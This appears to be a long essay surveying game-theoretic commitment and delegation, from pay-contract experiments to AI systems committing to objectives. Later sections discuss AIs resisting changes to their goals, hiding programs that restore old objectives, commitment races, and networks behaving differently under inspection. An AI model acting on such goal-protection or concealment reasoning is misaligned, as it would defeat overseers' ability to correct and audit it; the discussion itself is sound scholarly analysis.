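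Economists call results of this sort folk theorems. The name comes from the study of repeated games, where players can sustain many outcomes by threatening to punish each other later. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on commitment devices, describes the results on delegation as "partial folk theorems" for games played only once. These games have no later round for punishment, so the contracts have to specify it.

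The quantity example shows how a contract can do this. Together, the two firms can earn at most 36, by making 6 units in total and selling them at 9 each. Suppose the owners want to split this equally, so that each firm makes 3 units and earns 18. Each owner promises her manager a bonus if the firm's profit reaches 18. If it doesn't, he gets a much smaller payment for each unit he makes, up to 12 units.

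If both managers make 3 units, both get the bonus and neither has a reason to change. Suppose owner 2 writes a different contract to try to earn more than 18. The firms can't earn more than 36 together, so firm 1 would have to earn less than 18. If manager 1 can still get his firm to 18, he will do so, and owner 2's plan fails. If he can't, he collects the smaller payment by making 12 units, which pushes the price below cost, and firm 2 loses money. As long as the managers don't randomise, no contract earns owner 2 more than 18, so she may as well use the same one as owner 1.

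Under this contract, flooding the market is also an equilibrium. If each manager expects the other to make 12 units, neither can reach the bonus and both will make 12. Both would rather have the bonus, which is a reason to expect them to avoid this outcome, but the contract doesn't rule it out. The theorem's result is stronger because the chosen outcome is the only equilibrium. Economists are still working on when delegation leads to a single outcome. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, report equilibria that are robust to small changes in payoffs, to communication before play and to the way players learn.

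The theorem shows that commitment can prevent waste, but it predicts very little. The same contract works with profit targets of 24 and 12, or of 30 and 6, so equilibrium doesn't determine how the owners divide the 36. Equilibrium doesn't guarantee efficiency either. Even if any contract is allowed, two quotas of 4 units are still an equilibrium when demand is certain, and so are two contracts with the weight 0.2. Rational owners whose contracts everybody can see could therefore earn 11.52 each, 16 each, 18 each, or 30 for one firm and 6 for the other.

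The owners therefore face an equilibrium selection problem before their managers make any units. If both set a target of 24, the managers can't both reach it. The only outcome (again without randomising) is that both make 12 units, the price falls to zero, and each firm loses 36.

### Do people choose the contracts that theory predicts?

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the quantity model with 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The price was 60 minus total output, and production was free. Each owner could pay her manager for profit alone or add the equilibrium bonus of 12 per unit sold. After both contracts were announced, each manager chose to make 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. Everybody worked from payoff tables and kept the same role for 15 "years", and owners chose contracts again each year.

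In theory, two managers make 20 units each if neither has the bonus and 24 each if both do. If only one has it, he makes 28 and the other cuts back to 16. The only owner offering the bonus should therefore earn 448 instead of 400.

Owners mostly left out the bonus. Huck and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment to see whether it mattered that firms met the same rival repeatedly or that managers had several quarters a year to learn.

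| | Same rival throughout, four quarters a year | New rival each year, four quarters a year | New rival each year, one decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners choosing the sales bonus** | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| **Output with the bonus, against a rival without it (theory: 28)** | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| **Output without the bonus, against a rival with it (theory: 16)** | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

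Cooperation between the owners explains only part of this. People cooperate in prisoner's dilemma experiments, but usually less often than these owners did, and they tend to cooperate less over time. In this experiment, however, owners chose the bonus less often over time in the two versions with quarters. In one of them, no owner chose it in the last five years, even though each owner met a new rival every year.

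The last two rows of the table contain a better explanation. Managers without the bonus made well over 16 units instead of giving way to aggressive rivals, which cost their own firms money and cost the aggressive firm more. In the version with a fixed rival, an owner who was the only one to offer the bonus earned 293 on average, far below the predicted 448 and below the 400 an owner should earn when both managers maximise profit. Given how managers behaved, paying for profit alone was the better contract whatever the other owner did, so the owners weren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

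Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their rivals. If so, the managers cared about something besides the money their contracts paid, and the theory was wrong about how they would respond to a rival. A player who commits to an aggressive objective needs the rival to accept the smaller share, and in this experiment rivals often refused.

Delegation worked better in a bargaining experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001). They studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. According to Huck and colleagues, proposers earned significantly more when they used a delegate. Responders may have been less willing to punish an unfair offer when this would also hurt the delegate.

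Potters and Yang tested both kinds of competition with 180 participants at Tilburg University. Each principal set her agent's objective by choosing any weight from 0 to 2 for her own payoff, and the other principal's payoff received 1 minus that weight. A weight of 1 gave the agent the principal's own objective. A weight above 1 made him want the other side to do badly, and a weight below 1 made him want it to do well. Each weight applied for three rounds, and both pairs of players saw both weights before the agents moved.

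| | Quantity-type game | Price-type game |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted weight** | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| **Average weight chosen** | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| **Principal's predicted payoff without delegation** | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| **Principal's predicted payoff with delegation** | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| **Principal's average payoff** | 64.5 | 44.6 |

In the quantity-type game, principals made their agents competitive and both sides ended up worse off, as theory predicts. In the price-type game, most principals also made their agents competitive and earned about what they would have earned without delegation, although theory predicts that they would make them cooperative and gain a lot. The weights hardly changed over the 21 rounds that counted, so there is little sign that the players were slowly learning the equilibrium. The version published in 2025 reports the same pattern.

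Potters and Yang trace the failure in the price-type game to the agents, who cooperated more than their contracts gave them reason to. A principal gains little by making an already cooperative agent more cooperative. Potters and Yang calculate from the agents' actual responses that the equilibrium weights would have been about 1.10 in the price-type game and 1.16 in the quantity-type game. Principals in the quantity-type game chose an average weight close to 1.4, which was too competitive given how these agents behaved, so the theory's apparent success in that game is less impressive.

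The two experiments had different results on whether principals choose aggressive contracts in quantity competition. In Potters and Yang's experiment, agents also punished aggressive rivals, but not enough to make aggression clearly unprofitable. Their principals could also choose from a continuous range of weights, while the owners in Berlin had only two contracts. A further experiment, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts*, let owners choose the type of contract as well as its terms, and found that managers' output responded to neither. One reason it suggests is that managers who think their share of the profit is unfair may not behave as the model assumes.

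Potters and Yang summarise some evidence from real firms. Kedia (2006) found that executives' pay depended less on profit and more on sales in industries where the theory predicts aggressive contracts. Bloomfield (2018) found that pay based on revenue was more common in concentrated industries where firms competed on quantity. This fits Fershtman and Judd's result that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. The pattern appeared only after firms had to disclose how they paid their executives, as one would expect if a contract can influence a rival only when the rival can see it.

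Such data can't settle the question, because it is hard to measure the terms of a pay contract or to tell how an industry competes, and pay may change how firms compete. The field evidence is weaker still for price competition, where mutual commitment should help both firms. Bloomfield had no reliable data to test whether firms that compete on price pay their executives to compete less aggressively.

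## Making the commitment visible and binding

Every gain described so far depends on the other players seeing the adopted objective. They must know what it is, must have good reason to believe it, and must know that the player can't change it back in secret. (The agent may also develop reasons of its own to go back, which is a separate problem.)

### Contracts that nobody else can see

In the quantity example, suppose firm 2 expects firm 1's owner to pay her manager for revenue but can't see the contract. Firm 2 then makes 3 units whatever the contract's terms are. Against 3 units, firm 1's most profitable output is 4.5 units, which earns 20.25, so the owner would do better to secretly pay her manager for profit instead. Firm 2 can work this out, so it won't cut its output to 3. The only outputs consistent with this reasoning are the original 4 units each.

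The general result, from Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), is that a game played through agents with unobservable contracts has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game without agents. It assumes everybody knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

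Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. When they fail, the terms a principal writes to motivate her agent, or to share risk with him, can commit him as a side effect. For instance, an owner who can't watch her salesman may have to pay him a commission. A rival who knows the trade can infer the commission without seeing the contract, because the owner would have wanted it even without rivals.

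In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out two further limits to Katz's result. Outsiders can often see that a player has hired a delegate even if they can't see the contract. And in games where players take turns, some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out, so a secret contract may matter by making such a threat credible.

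Their example is a bargaining game over $6. The proposer offers the responder either $1 or $5, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for himself will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. Now suppose the responder can pay to hire a delegate. A tough contract rewards the delegate for rejecting the low offer and accepting the high one, and a weak contract rewards him for accepting either. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. A high offer gets her $1, while a low offer gets her $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. She therefore makes the low offer if she thinks the chance of a weak contract is above one in five.

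In some equilibria the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume that any delegate had a weak contract. In others the responder hires a delegate, usually with a tough contract, and the proposer offers $5. Koçkesen and Ok find the second kind more plausible. Hiring costs money, and a delegate with a weak contract would bring in only the $1 that the responder could have had for free. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore infer that the contract is tough.

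They prove a broader version for two-player games in which players take turns. The game must have a Nash equilibrium that the delegating player prefers to the outcome of playing for himself, and in which the other player responds rationally throughout. If hiring a delegate is cheap enough, the player hires one in every equilibrium that meets the restrictions they place on beliefs. The result doesn't help player 1 in the robot game, because that game has only one Nash equilibrium.

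### When the observer is sometimes wrong

Now suppose player 2 receives a report of which objective player 1 has adopted, and the report is wrong 5% of the time. In the robot game, player 1 can keep its original objective, under which its robot steals (T), or adopt the bonus of 3, under which its robot refrains (R). After seeing the report, player 2 controls access (C) or leaves it free (F). The payoffs, with player 1's first, are still 1, 2 for (T, C); 6, 0 for (T, F); 0, 1 for (R, C); and 4, 4 for (R, F).

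With a perfect report, player 1 adopts the bonus and gets 4. If the report is even slightly unreliable, say wrong one time in a million, this is no longer an equilibrium. If player 2 is certain that player 1 has adopted the bonus, it will treat any report of theft as an error and play F anyway. Player 1 can then keep its original objective, steal, and get 6. If player 2 is certain that player 1 will steal, it will dismiss any report of restraint and play C. Player 1 then does better by stealing, which gets it 1 rather than 0. So (T, C) is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning those without randomising.

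Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in the follower's observation of the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998) explain in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the game in which both players move at once, provided the follower always has a single best response.

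Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. We can find the corresponding equilibrium of the robot game in two steps.

Let p be the probability that player 1 steals. Player 2 prefers F when the probability of R is above 2/5. For player 2 to be willing to randomise after a report of theft, that probability must be exactly 2/5:

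0.05(1 − p) / [0.05(1 − p) + 0.95p] = 2/5, which gives p = 3/41, or about 7.3%.

After a report of restraint, player 2 is nearly certain that the report is true and plays F. Let y be the probability that player 2 plays F after a report of theft. Player 1 then gets 1.25 + 4.75y from stealing and 3.8 + 0.2y from refraining. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if these payoffs are equal, so y is about 0.56, and player 1 gets about 3.91 either way. A 5% error therefore lowers player 1's payoff by only 0.09 compared with perfect observation.

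The same calculation works for other error rates:

| Error rate | Player 1 steals | Player 2 plays F after a report of theft | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 59% | 3.98 | 3.94 |
| 5% | 7.3% | 56% | 3.91 | 3.71 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 51% | 3.80 | 3.43 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 38% | 3.50 | 2.91 |
| 30% | 39.1% | 13% | 2.96 | 2.43 |

When the error rate exceeds one third, (T, C) is the only equilibrium, mixed or pure. Below one third, there is another mixed equilibrium, close to (T, C). With a 5% error rate, player 1 steals about 97% of the time in that equilibrium and gets about 1.07.

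### Which equilibrium is more plausible?

The equilibrium worth 3.91 looks contrived. Player 1 is indifferent between its options, and it steals 7.3% of the time only because that keeps player 2 indifferent too. By contrast, once the players reach (T, C), either would lose by changing its action alone. Schlag (2001) found that almost all of a wide variety of evolutionary and learning processes, applied to Bagwell's example, allow the equilibrium in which player 1 has no first-mover advantage.

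But player 1 is stuck at (T, C) only if player 2 is more than 96% sure of theft before the report arrives. With a 5% error, player 2's best response is to follow the report whenever its initial estimate of the chance of restraint is between about 3.4% and 92.7%. If player 2 follows the report, player 1 gets 3.8 by adopting the bonus and 1.25 by stealing.

Suppose one player in twenty refrains for reasons of its own. Even if all the others steal, a report of restraint is now as likely to be true as false, which is enough for player 2 to play F. The others then gain by adopting the bonus, so (T, C) is no longer an equilibrium. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* studies leaders who know something about themselves that the follower doesn't. With this kind of uncertainty, the follower can learn something from the report.

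Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's result on 142 students in Berlin, in a game with the same structure as the robot game but different payoffs. Leaders chose whether to commit, followers received a report with a known error rate, and everyone faced a new opponent each round.

| Error rate | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
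| 1%, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise initially discouraged leaders when it was large enough to notice, but most learned to commit anyway. They could do so because followers took the reports at face value. In the noisy games, followers who saw a report of commitment responded as if it were false in only 16 of 212 cases. (Leaders did worse at committing with perfect reports than with a 1% error. Huck and Müller suspect that the simpler game bored them.)

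So the equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome is the better prediction for games like this one, at least when people have had some practice. One reason for caution is that the errors in the laboratory came from drawing numbered chips from an urn, while outside it a player who intends to steal will try to produce a false report of restraint. In the robot game, commitment can still work despite quite a lot of deception. If player 2 follows the reports and a player that refrains is reported accurately 95% of the time, player 1 does better to refrain unless it can hide its theft more than 56% of the time.

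Mixed equilibria don't preserve the advantage of commitment in every game. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, for generic payoffs (all but exceptional combinations), small observation noise leaves at least one of the original subgame-perfect outcomes approximately intact. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) identifies an economically natural exception, in which the leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

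A small cost of observing the leader can undermine commitment as much as noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including the one where firms choose quantities in turn, the leader's commitment is worthless if the follower has to pay even a little to observe it. In the quantity game, the leader has a single most profitable quantity however often the follower looks, so it never randomises. The follower can predict that quantity and has no reason to pay to see it, so the leader could change it without the follower noticing.

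The robot game is different because player 1 can randomise. If looking lowers player 2's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 steals 5% of the time and player 2 looks 40% of the time and otherwise plays F. Player 1's expected payoff is 4, the same as if player 2 always looked.

### Contracts that the parties can rewrite in secret

Suppose the responder in the bargaining game publishes his delegate's tough contract, and the proposer offers $1 anyway. The contract pays the delegate to refuse, which loses the responder $1. The responder and the delegate would both do better with a new contract that paid the delegate slightly more for accepting than the old one pays him for refusing. A proposer who foresees this will offer $1 from the start.

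Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why this problem is general. If a contract relies on a threat that would hurt the principal, the principal and the agent will want to rewrite the contract as soon as they have to carry out the threat. If nothing hinders renegotiation, the contract has no strategic effect. In the robot game the temptation arises even earlier, because player 1 can show player 2 the objective with the bonus and then restore the original one before play. If player 2 can't detect the switch, it is in the same position as if it had never seen the contract.

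A commitment can survive if something hinders renegotiation, and the economic models mostly rely on the two parties knowing different things. In Dewatripont's 1988 model, a firm signs a contract with a labour union, and a potential competitor sees the contract before deciding whether to enter the market. The union can offer new terms after that decision, but by then the firm has learned something relevant that the union doesn't know. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen, this difference in information can preserve enough of the original contract to keep the competitor out.

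In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) study two principals who publicly announce contracts with their agents but can always renegotiate them in secret. Each agent has private information about himself. An agent can refuse to give up the public contract, so the public terms limit what the secret contract can contain. Whether the announcement still influences the other side depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and on how the opponent's action directly affects each principal. The same two factors determine whether a player who commits should be tougher or softer.

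Gerratana and Koçkesen consider a player who signs a contract with a third party who can't see the opponent's move. In one of their bargaining games, the contract lowers the player's payment to the third party if she punishes the opponent for a bad move, which makes punishing worthwhile. If the opponent makes the bad move, the player would like to renegotiate. But the third party can't tell whether she has a good reason or is just trying to pay less, so he refuses, and the threat remains credible. Hiding the move from the third party doesn't protect the commitment in every game, though. In their version of the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but disagree about how, renegotiation leaves only the outcome the players would have reached without contracts.

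### Racing to commit first

Even a visible and irreversible commitment can come too late to influence an opponent who has already made one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each can verify what the other has done, but only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

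To see how often this might happen, suppose incompatible demands lead to a conflict that leaves both AIs with nothing. If only one AI locks in its demand, the other sees this in time and accepts 40% of the resource. If neither locks in a demand, they split the resource equally.

| | AI 2 locks in 60% | AI 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 locks in 60%** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **AI 1 waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

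This game has two equilibria in which one AI locks in its demand and the other waits, and a symmetric one in which each locks in its demand with probability 1/5. In the symmetric equilibrium, they end up in conflict 4% of the time and get 48 each on average. If the only demand they could lock in were 90%, the larger prize for committing first would lead each to lock it in with probability 4/5. They would then end up in conflict 64% of the time and get only 18 each on average.

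Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, study a related choice about timing, in which each player chooses which of two periods to move in. A player who moves early can force the opponent to respond to its action, while a player who moves late can respond to the opponent's.

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose, would feel pressure to commit before they had thought enough. He calls such agents "bullies" because they make threats whenever threats are likely to work, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. An agent that commits first can therefore exploit another that learns of the commitment.

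An agent that can predict another's commitment by thinking about it is in the same position as if it had seen it, even if the other hasn't acted yet, so committing "first" isn't a matter of clock time. Such an agent would gain by committing before it thinks about the other agent at all, and so before it knows whether its commitment is wise. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit to punishing bullies but have slightly different ideas about which demands are fair. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war.

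One objection is that any capable AI would see this coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be early might make it commit before it was that capable. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI, unlike a person, could make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, and that it might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He says he holds his claims weakly, and his argument doesn't show how common such agents would be.

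Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI risk, has answered that only agents that respond foolishly to commitments would get into such races. Suppose he and another agent have $10 to divide, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other agent demands $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other agent's expected payoff is then slightly below $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than its fair share, however early it commits.

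Carrying out this policy loses him money on average, because accepting the demand would give him $4 for certain, while refusing one time in six gives him about $3.33. An agent of the kind Kokotajlo describes would therefore give in once it faced the demand. Yudkowsky's policy benefits him only if others expect it and moderate their demands, so he has to assume that the other agent knows about the policy before it commits and responds to incentives. An agent that has already locked in a demand for 60% can't lower it, so refusing loses both sides money and no longer deters anybody.

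The policy also depends on what each side thinks is fair. Suppose each agent believes that it deserves 60%. If one demands 60%, the other thinks the first deserves only 40% and accepts with a probability slightly below 2/3. About a third of the time, they fail to agree, although neither meant to exploit the other. This is still much better than the certain war in Kokotajlo's example.

Kokotajlo agrees that sensible agents would probably handle such situations well. But an agent that refuses unfair demands even when refusing leaves it worse off is not a consequentialist in his narrow sense, and he isn't confident that the AI systems people build will reason as Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky has offered the policy as a feature that a solution should have, but he hasn't derived it from a general theory of decision. The policy is a good answer to races between agents that can see each other's policies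 in time. The AIs in the 60% example can't, and a shorter delay in verification would help them more than a better theory of fairness.

### Verifying a program's objective

If a representative is a program, the other players may be able to inspect it. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, build on research about computer agents that are transparent to each other. Such agents can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and so avoid failures such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI could make a credible commitment by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* considers commitments that others can verify after play. Verifying afterward may be easier to arrange, but it deters cheating only if a player who fails the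 check has something to lose.

A smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that makes payments automatically, could provide that loss. A player could deposit money that the program would pay to somebody else if the player broke its commitment, much as Schelling's buyer would have lost his bet. The deposit and the rule would be public, and neither side could secretly change them. But the program can act only on information that reaches the ledger. It can check whether a payment was above $16,000 more easily than whether a robot stole, and it can't check what the robot was trying to achieve.

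In all of these proposals, the other players must be able to tell from what they inspect what the representative will do. This is feasible for a short program with an explicit utility function, although the player must also prove that it is running the program it showed. It is much harder for a trained neural network, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and no reliable method exists for reading an objective from them. An audit can be imperfect, as the robot game shows, but the auditor needs some idea of how often audits are wrong. Nobody knows that error rate for a network that may behave differently during an inspection.

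Some commitments are harder to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, an AI might promise to demand no more than it would have if its opponent had refused to cooperate. To check this, the opponent has to know what the AI would have demanded in a situation that never arose. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists as an open question whether verifying a change in the AI's goal could replace this check. Work that assumes players can already make binding commitments, such as *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, doesn't address how to enforce them.

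## Whether the new objective lasts

An adopted objective may later disappear, even if other players can see it and believe in it. In the robot game, player 1's bonus for refraining from theft leads player 2 to leave access free. Measured by its original objective, player 1 would then get 6 by stealing and only 4 by refraining. If it still cares about that objective, it has a reason to drop the bonus. An objective can also die out without any agent dropping it, if agents with other objectives do better and become more common.

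### A threat that fails to deter

Player 1 gives up 2 by keeping its promise, but still gets more than the 1 it would have got without the promise. A failed threat is a harder test of whether the new objective lasts, because the player gains nothing by carrying it out.

Philosophers discuss this problem through a case called the deterrence paradox. A country's leader faces an enemy who may launch a nuclear attack, and she wants to minimise harm to everybody, including the enemy's people. Suppose peace is worth 0 to her, an attack without retaliation −100, and an attack followed by retaliation −150. The enemy can read her character, so she can't bluff. The probability that he attacks is 5% if she sincerely intends to retaliate and 90% if she doesn't. Her average outcome is therefore −7.5 with the intention and −90 without it.

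MacIntosh's (2013) *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* uses this case, without the numbers, to compare theories of rational action. On the standard view, an action is rational only if the agent expects it to serve her aims best, and she can rationally intend only rational actions. Retaliation would add 50 units of harm and achieve nothing, so a leader who hates harm this much can't sincerely intend it, and she gets −90 as a result.

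In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier proposed a solution that judges the intention before the act. If forming an intention best serves the agent's aims, it is rational to form it and then to carry it out. So the leader should threaten to retaliate, and if the enemy attacks anyway, she should retaliate and end up with −150. Her defence is that she had to be a person who keeps such commitments to have a 95% chance of peace. MacIntosh finds this defence weak once the missiles have landed, because she has just learned that being that kind of person will make things worse, and it may be time to become a different kind.

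Gauthier later gave up this result. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that carrying out an intention is rational only if the agent still expects to end up better off than if she had never formed it. Player 1's restraint in the robot game passes this test, because 4 is more than 1. Retaliation fails it, because −150 is worse than anything the leader would have faced without the threat. The leader can foresee this, so she can't rationally make the threat, and her payoff is again −90.

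MacIntosh objects that this rule exposes the leader to a nearly certain disaster in order to protect her from an unlikely one. The rule also forbids some friendly commitments. Suppose your partner moves first and has an 80% chance of cooperating if you are committed to cooperating whatever he does. If mutual cooperation is worth 50, mutual defection 20, and cooperating with a defector 0, the commitment is worth 40 on average, twice what you get without it. But one time in five you would have to cooperate with a partner who has already defected, which leaves you worse off than if you had never committed. Gauthier accepted that his later theory rules this commitment out.

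Under either theory, an agent may fail to keep even the promises that the theory counts as rational, because of what MacIntosh calls the reversion problem. Gauthier wanted agents to judge their actions by the intentions they had formed, but he didn't require their desires to change. Once player 2 has left access free, an intention to steal best serves player 1's desires. If it was rational to adopt the first intention because it was advantageous, it is now rational to replace it for the same reason. Player 2 can foresee this and will control access from the start. Gauthier suggested in correspondence that an agent whose commitments revert like this doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but he argues that no way of deliberating can prevent the reversion while the underlying desires stay the same.

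### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit thought it could be rational to make the commitment and irrational to carry it out. *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case he calls "Schelling's answer to armed robbery". A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway, to get rid of the witnesses. He swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, and begs the robber to shoot the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

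Parfit sees no conflict in saying that the man was rational to take the drug and that what he does under its influence is irrational. He rejects Gauthier's inference that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He imagines two people on an island, one of whom forces the other to work by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim can end his slavery by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. If he does this and the other man, in a lapse, still makes the threat, ignoring it will kill them both. Gauthier's first theory implies that ignoring it is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

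If Parfit is right, the leader in the deterrence case should, if she can, ensure that she would retaliate, even though retaliating would still be a mistake. Her commitment then lasts only as long as the drug, or whatever else overrides her judgement. If her judgement returns between the attack and the response, she won't retaliate, and an enemy who expects this has less reason to fear her.

### Changing the aim itself

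MacIntosh's own proposal is that the leader should change what she wants. She best serves her original desires by replacing them with desires that retaliation would satisfy. She would still want to minimise harm, except harm to an attacker whom she had to threaten. She can then sincerely intend to retaliate, because she would want to.

In the terms used for the robot game, she adopts a v that equals u everywhere except after an attack, where v ranks retaliation above restraint. This removes the reversion problem. When the threat fails, v gives her no reason to go back to u, because doing so would keep her from doing what she now most wants. She retaliates, and by u the outcome is −150. She accepted that risk when she changed her desires, and by her original desires it was a good one.

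MacIntosh allows the leader to back down in one case. If she discovers that no threat could have influenced this enemy, her new desire doesn't apply to him and she has no reason to retaliate. This may be hard to determine, because the attack is itself some evidence that he couldn't be deterred. Suppose one enemy in 100 attacks regardless and the others attack 4% of the time when threatened. After an attack, the probability that this enemy was undeterrable rises from 1% to about 20%.

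MacIntosh argues that the change is rationally required because the rival theories contradict themselves. Suppose the leader could have somebody brainwash her into wanting to retaliate. A theory that recommends whatever serves her aims must recommend this. But if it also forbids intending to act against those aims, it must forbid her to give herself that intention, so it recommends and forbids the same act. He extends the argument to theories in which the proper aim is objective, such as bringing about good states of affairs. For any fixed aim, there is a possible situation in which the only way to advance it is to stop having it. He gives the same answer to the charge of bad faith, since that charge assumes an aim the agent must always keep and he thinks no consistent theory can contain one.

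MacIntosh's argument depends on the assumption that if an intention is irrational, it is also irrational to produce it, which Parfit would reject. Parfit's robbery victim seems to be a counterexample, since he has excellent reason to produce irrational intentions in himself. On this view, "take the drug" can be good advice even though "retaliate" is bad advice, because they concern different acts. MacIntosh has shown that fixed aims lead to uncomfortable situations, but it is less clear that they lead to contradictions.

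MacIntosh also claims that a fully rational agent would need no brainwashing. Her desires would change automatically when a change was advantageous, much as her beliefs change when she gets new evidence. The comparison is doubtful, because beliefs respond to evidence, and offering somebody a prize for believing that it is raining doesn't make her believe it. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises the same doubt about intentions. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon, and you get the money before the time comes to drink. It seems very hard to form that intention when you know you will have no reason to drink. MacIntosh replies that an agent who can't change her desires in this way is irrational in that respect and will have to use technology.

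Gauthier, Parfit and MacIntosh all allow that locking in future behaviour can be rational. A program with an explicit, editable objective has the technology to do this, so their disagreement matters less for such a program. In practice, the important difference is whether the new objective v replaces the original objective u or is only a policy for achieving it. An agent that still has u will reconsider the policy after it has worked, while an agent that has only v will not.

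### Protecting a goal and trading it away

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable AI would normally resist any change to its goals. An AI that wants paperclips will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result. If it switched to wanting thumbtacks, it would make those instead, so it should refuse. By the same reasoning, an agent that has fully adopted v should protect v, even from attempts to restore u.

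Omohundro made an exception for an agent that reveals its new goal to an opponent, and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström developed this exception in a 2020 paper. They argue that the agent can't get the same benefit by keeping its old goal and acting as if it had the new one, because other agents respond to the goal itself. They conclude that an AI will usually want to make such a change only if its success depends on how other agents treat it and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI powerful enough to ignore other agents would not have this reason to change its goal.

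An agent that changes its objective for a good reason may do so again, and the second change can defeat the purpose of the first. In one example, an AI that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both adopt an objective giving half weight to each. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then demands that they adopt its objective or go to war. Suppose war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, and giving in would leave no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. By the shared objective, war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 50, so they give in. The first AI agreed to both changes, but by its original objective it is worse off, with no paperclips instead of 40.

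MacIntosh's theory permits this, since he says an agent may change her aims again whenever another set would better serve her new ones. *Moral Prisoners* had warned against choosing an objective by any function but the original, and following that rule prevents this kind of loss. The paperclip AI could build the rule into its new objective by adding a large penalty for any later change that would be worse by the original. But its ally wants the paperclip AI's concern for thumbtacks to last, and will trust it less if the original goal still affects when it may drop that concern.

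An agent might also arrange to lose its new objective. Before adopting it, the agent could hide a program that restores the old objective once the commitment has served its purpose. After the switch, the agent would no longer want the old objective back, so it would have to search for anything its earlier self might have hidden. The search would use resources, and other agents' suspicion that such a program exists makes the commitment less useful from the start.

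Miller and his co-authors expect these pressures to be strongest when many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AIs can't agree to limit the competition. Each AI would then give up more and more of its original goal to make a better impression on the others. Any that refused would die out, so the surviving objectives would be those that help an AI compete, whatever the AIs originally wanted.

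### Which preferences spread

Economists have studied this kind of selection with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games* (1992). Players choose actions that suit their preferences, and their actions determine their material payoffs. Preferences that bring higher material payoffs then become more common. The material payoff corresponds to the original objective u, and the preferences correspond to v, although nobody chooses the preferences.

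Suppose that in the earlier bargaining game, where the proposer offers $1 or $5 out of $6, some responders are too proud to accept $1. If proposers can see who is proud, they offer those responders $5 and everyone else $1. Proud responders earn five times as much, so pride spreads, even though actually refusing $1 never helps a responder.

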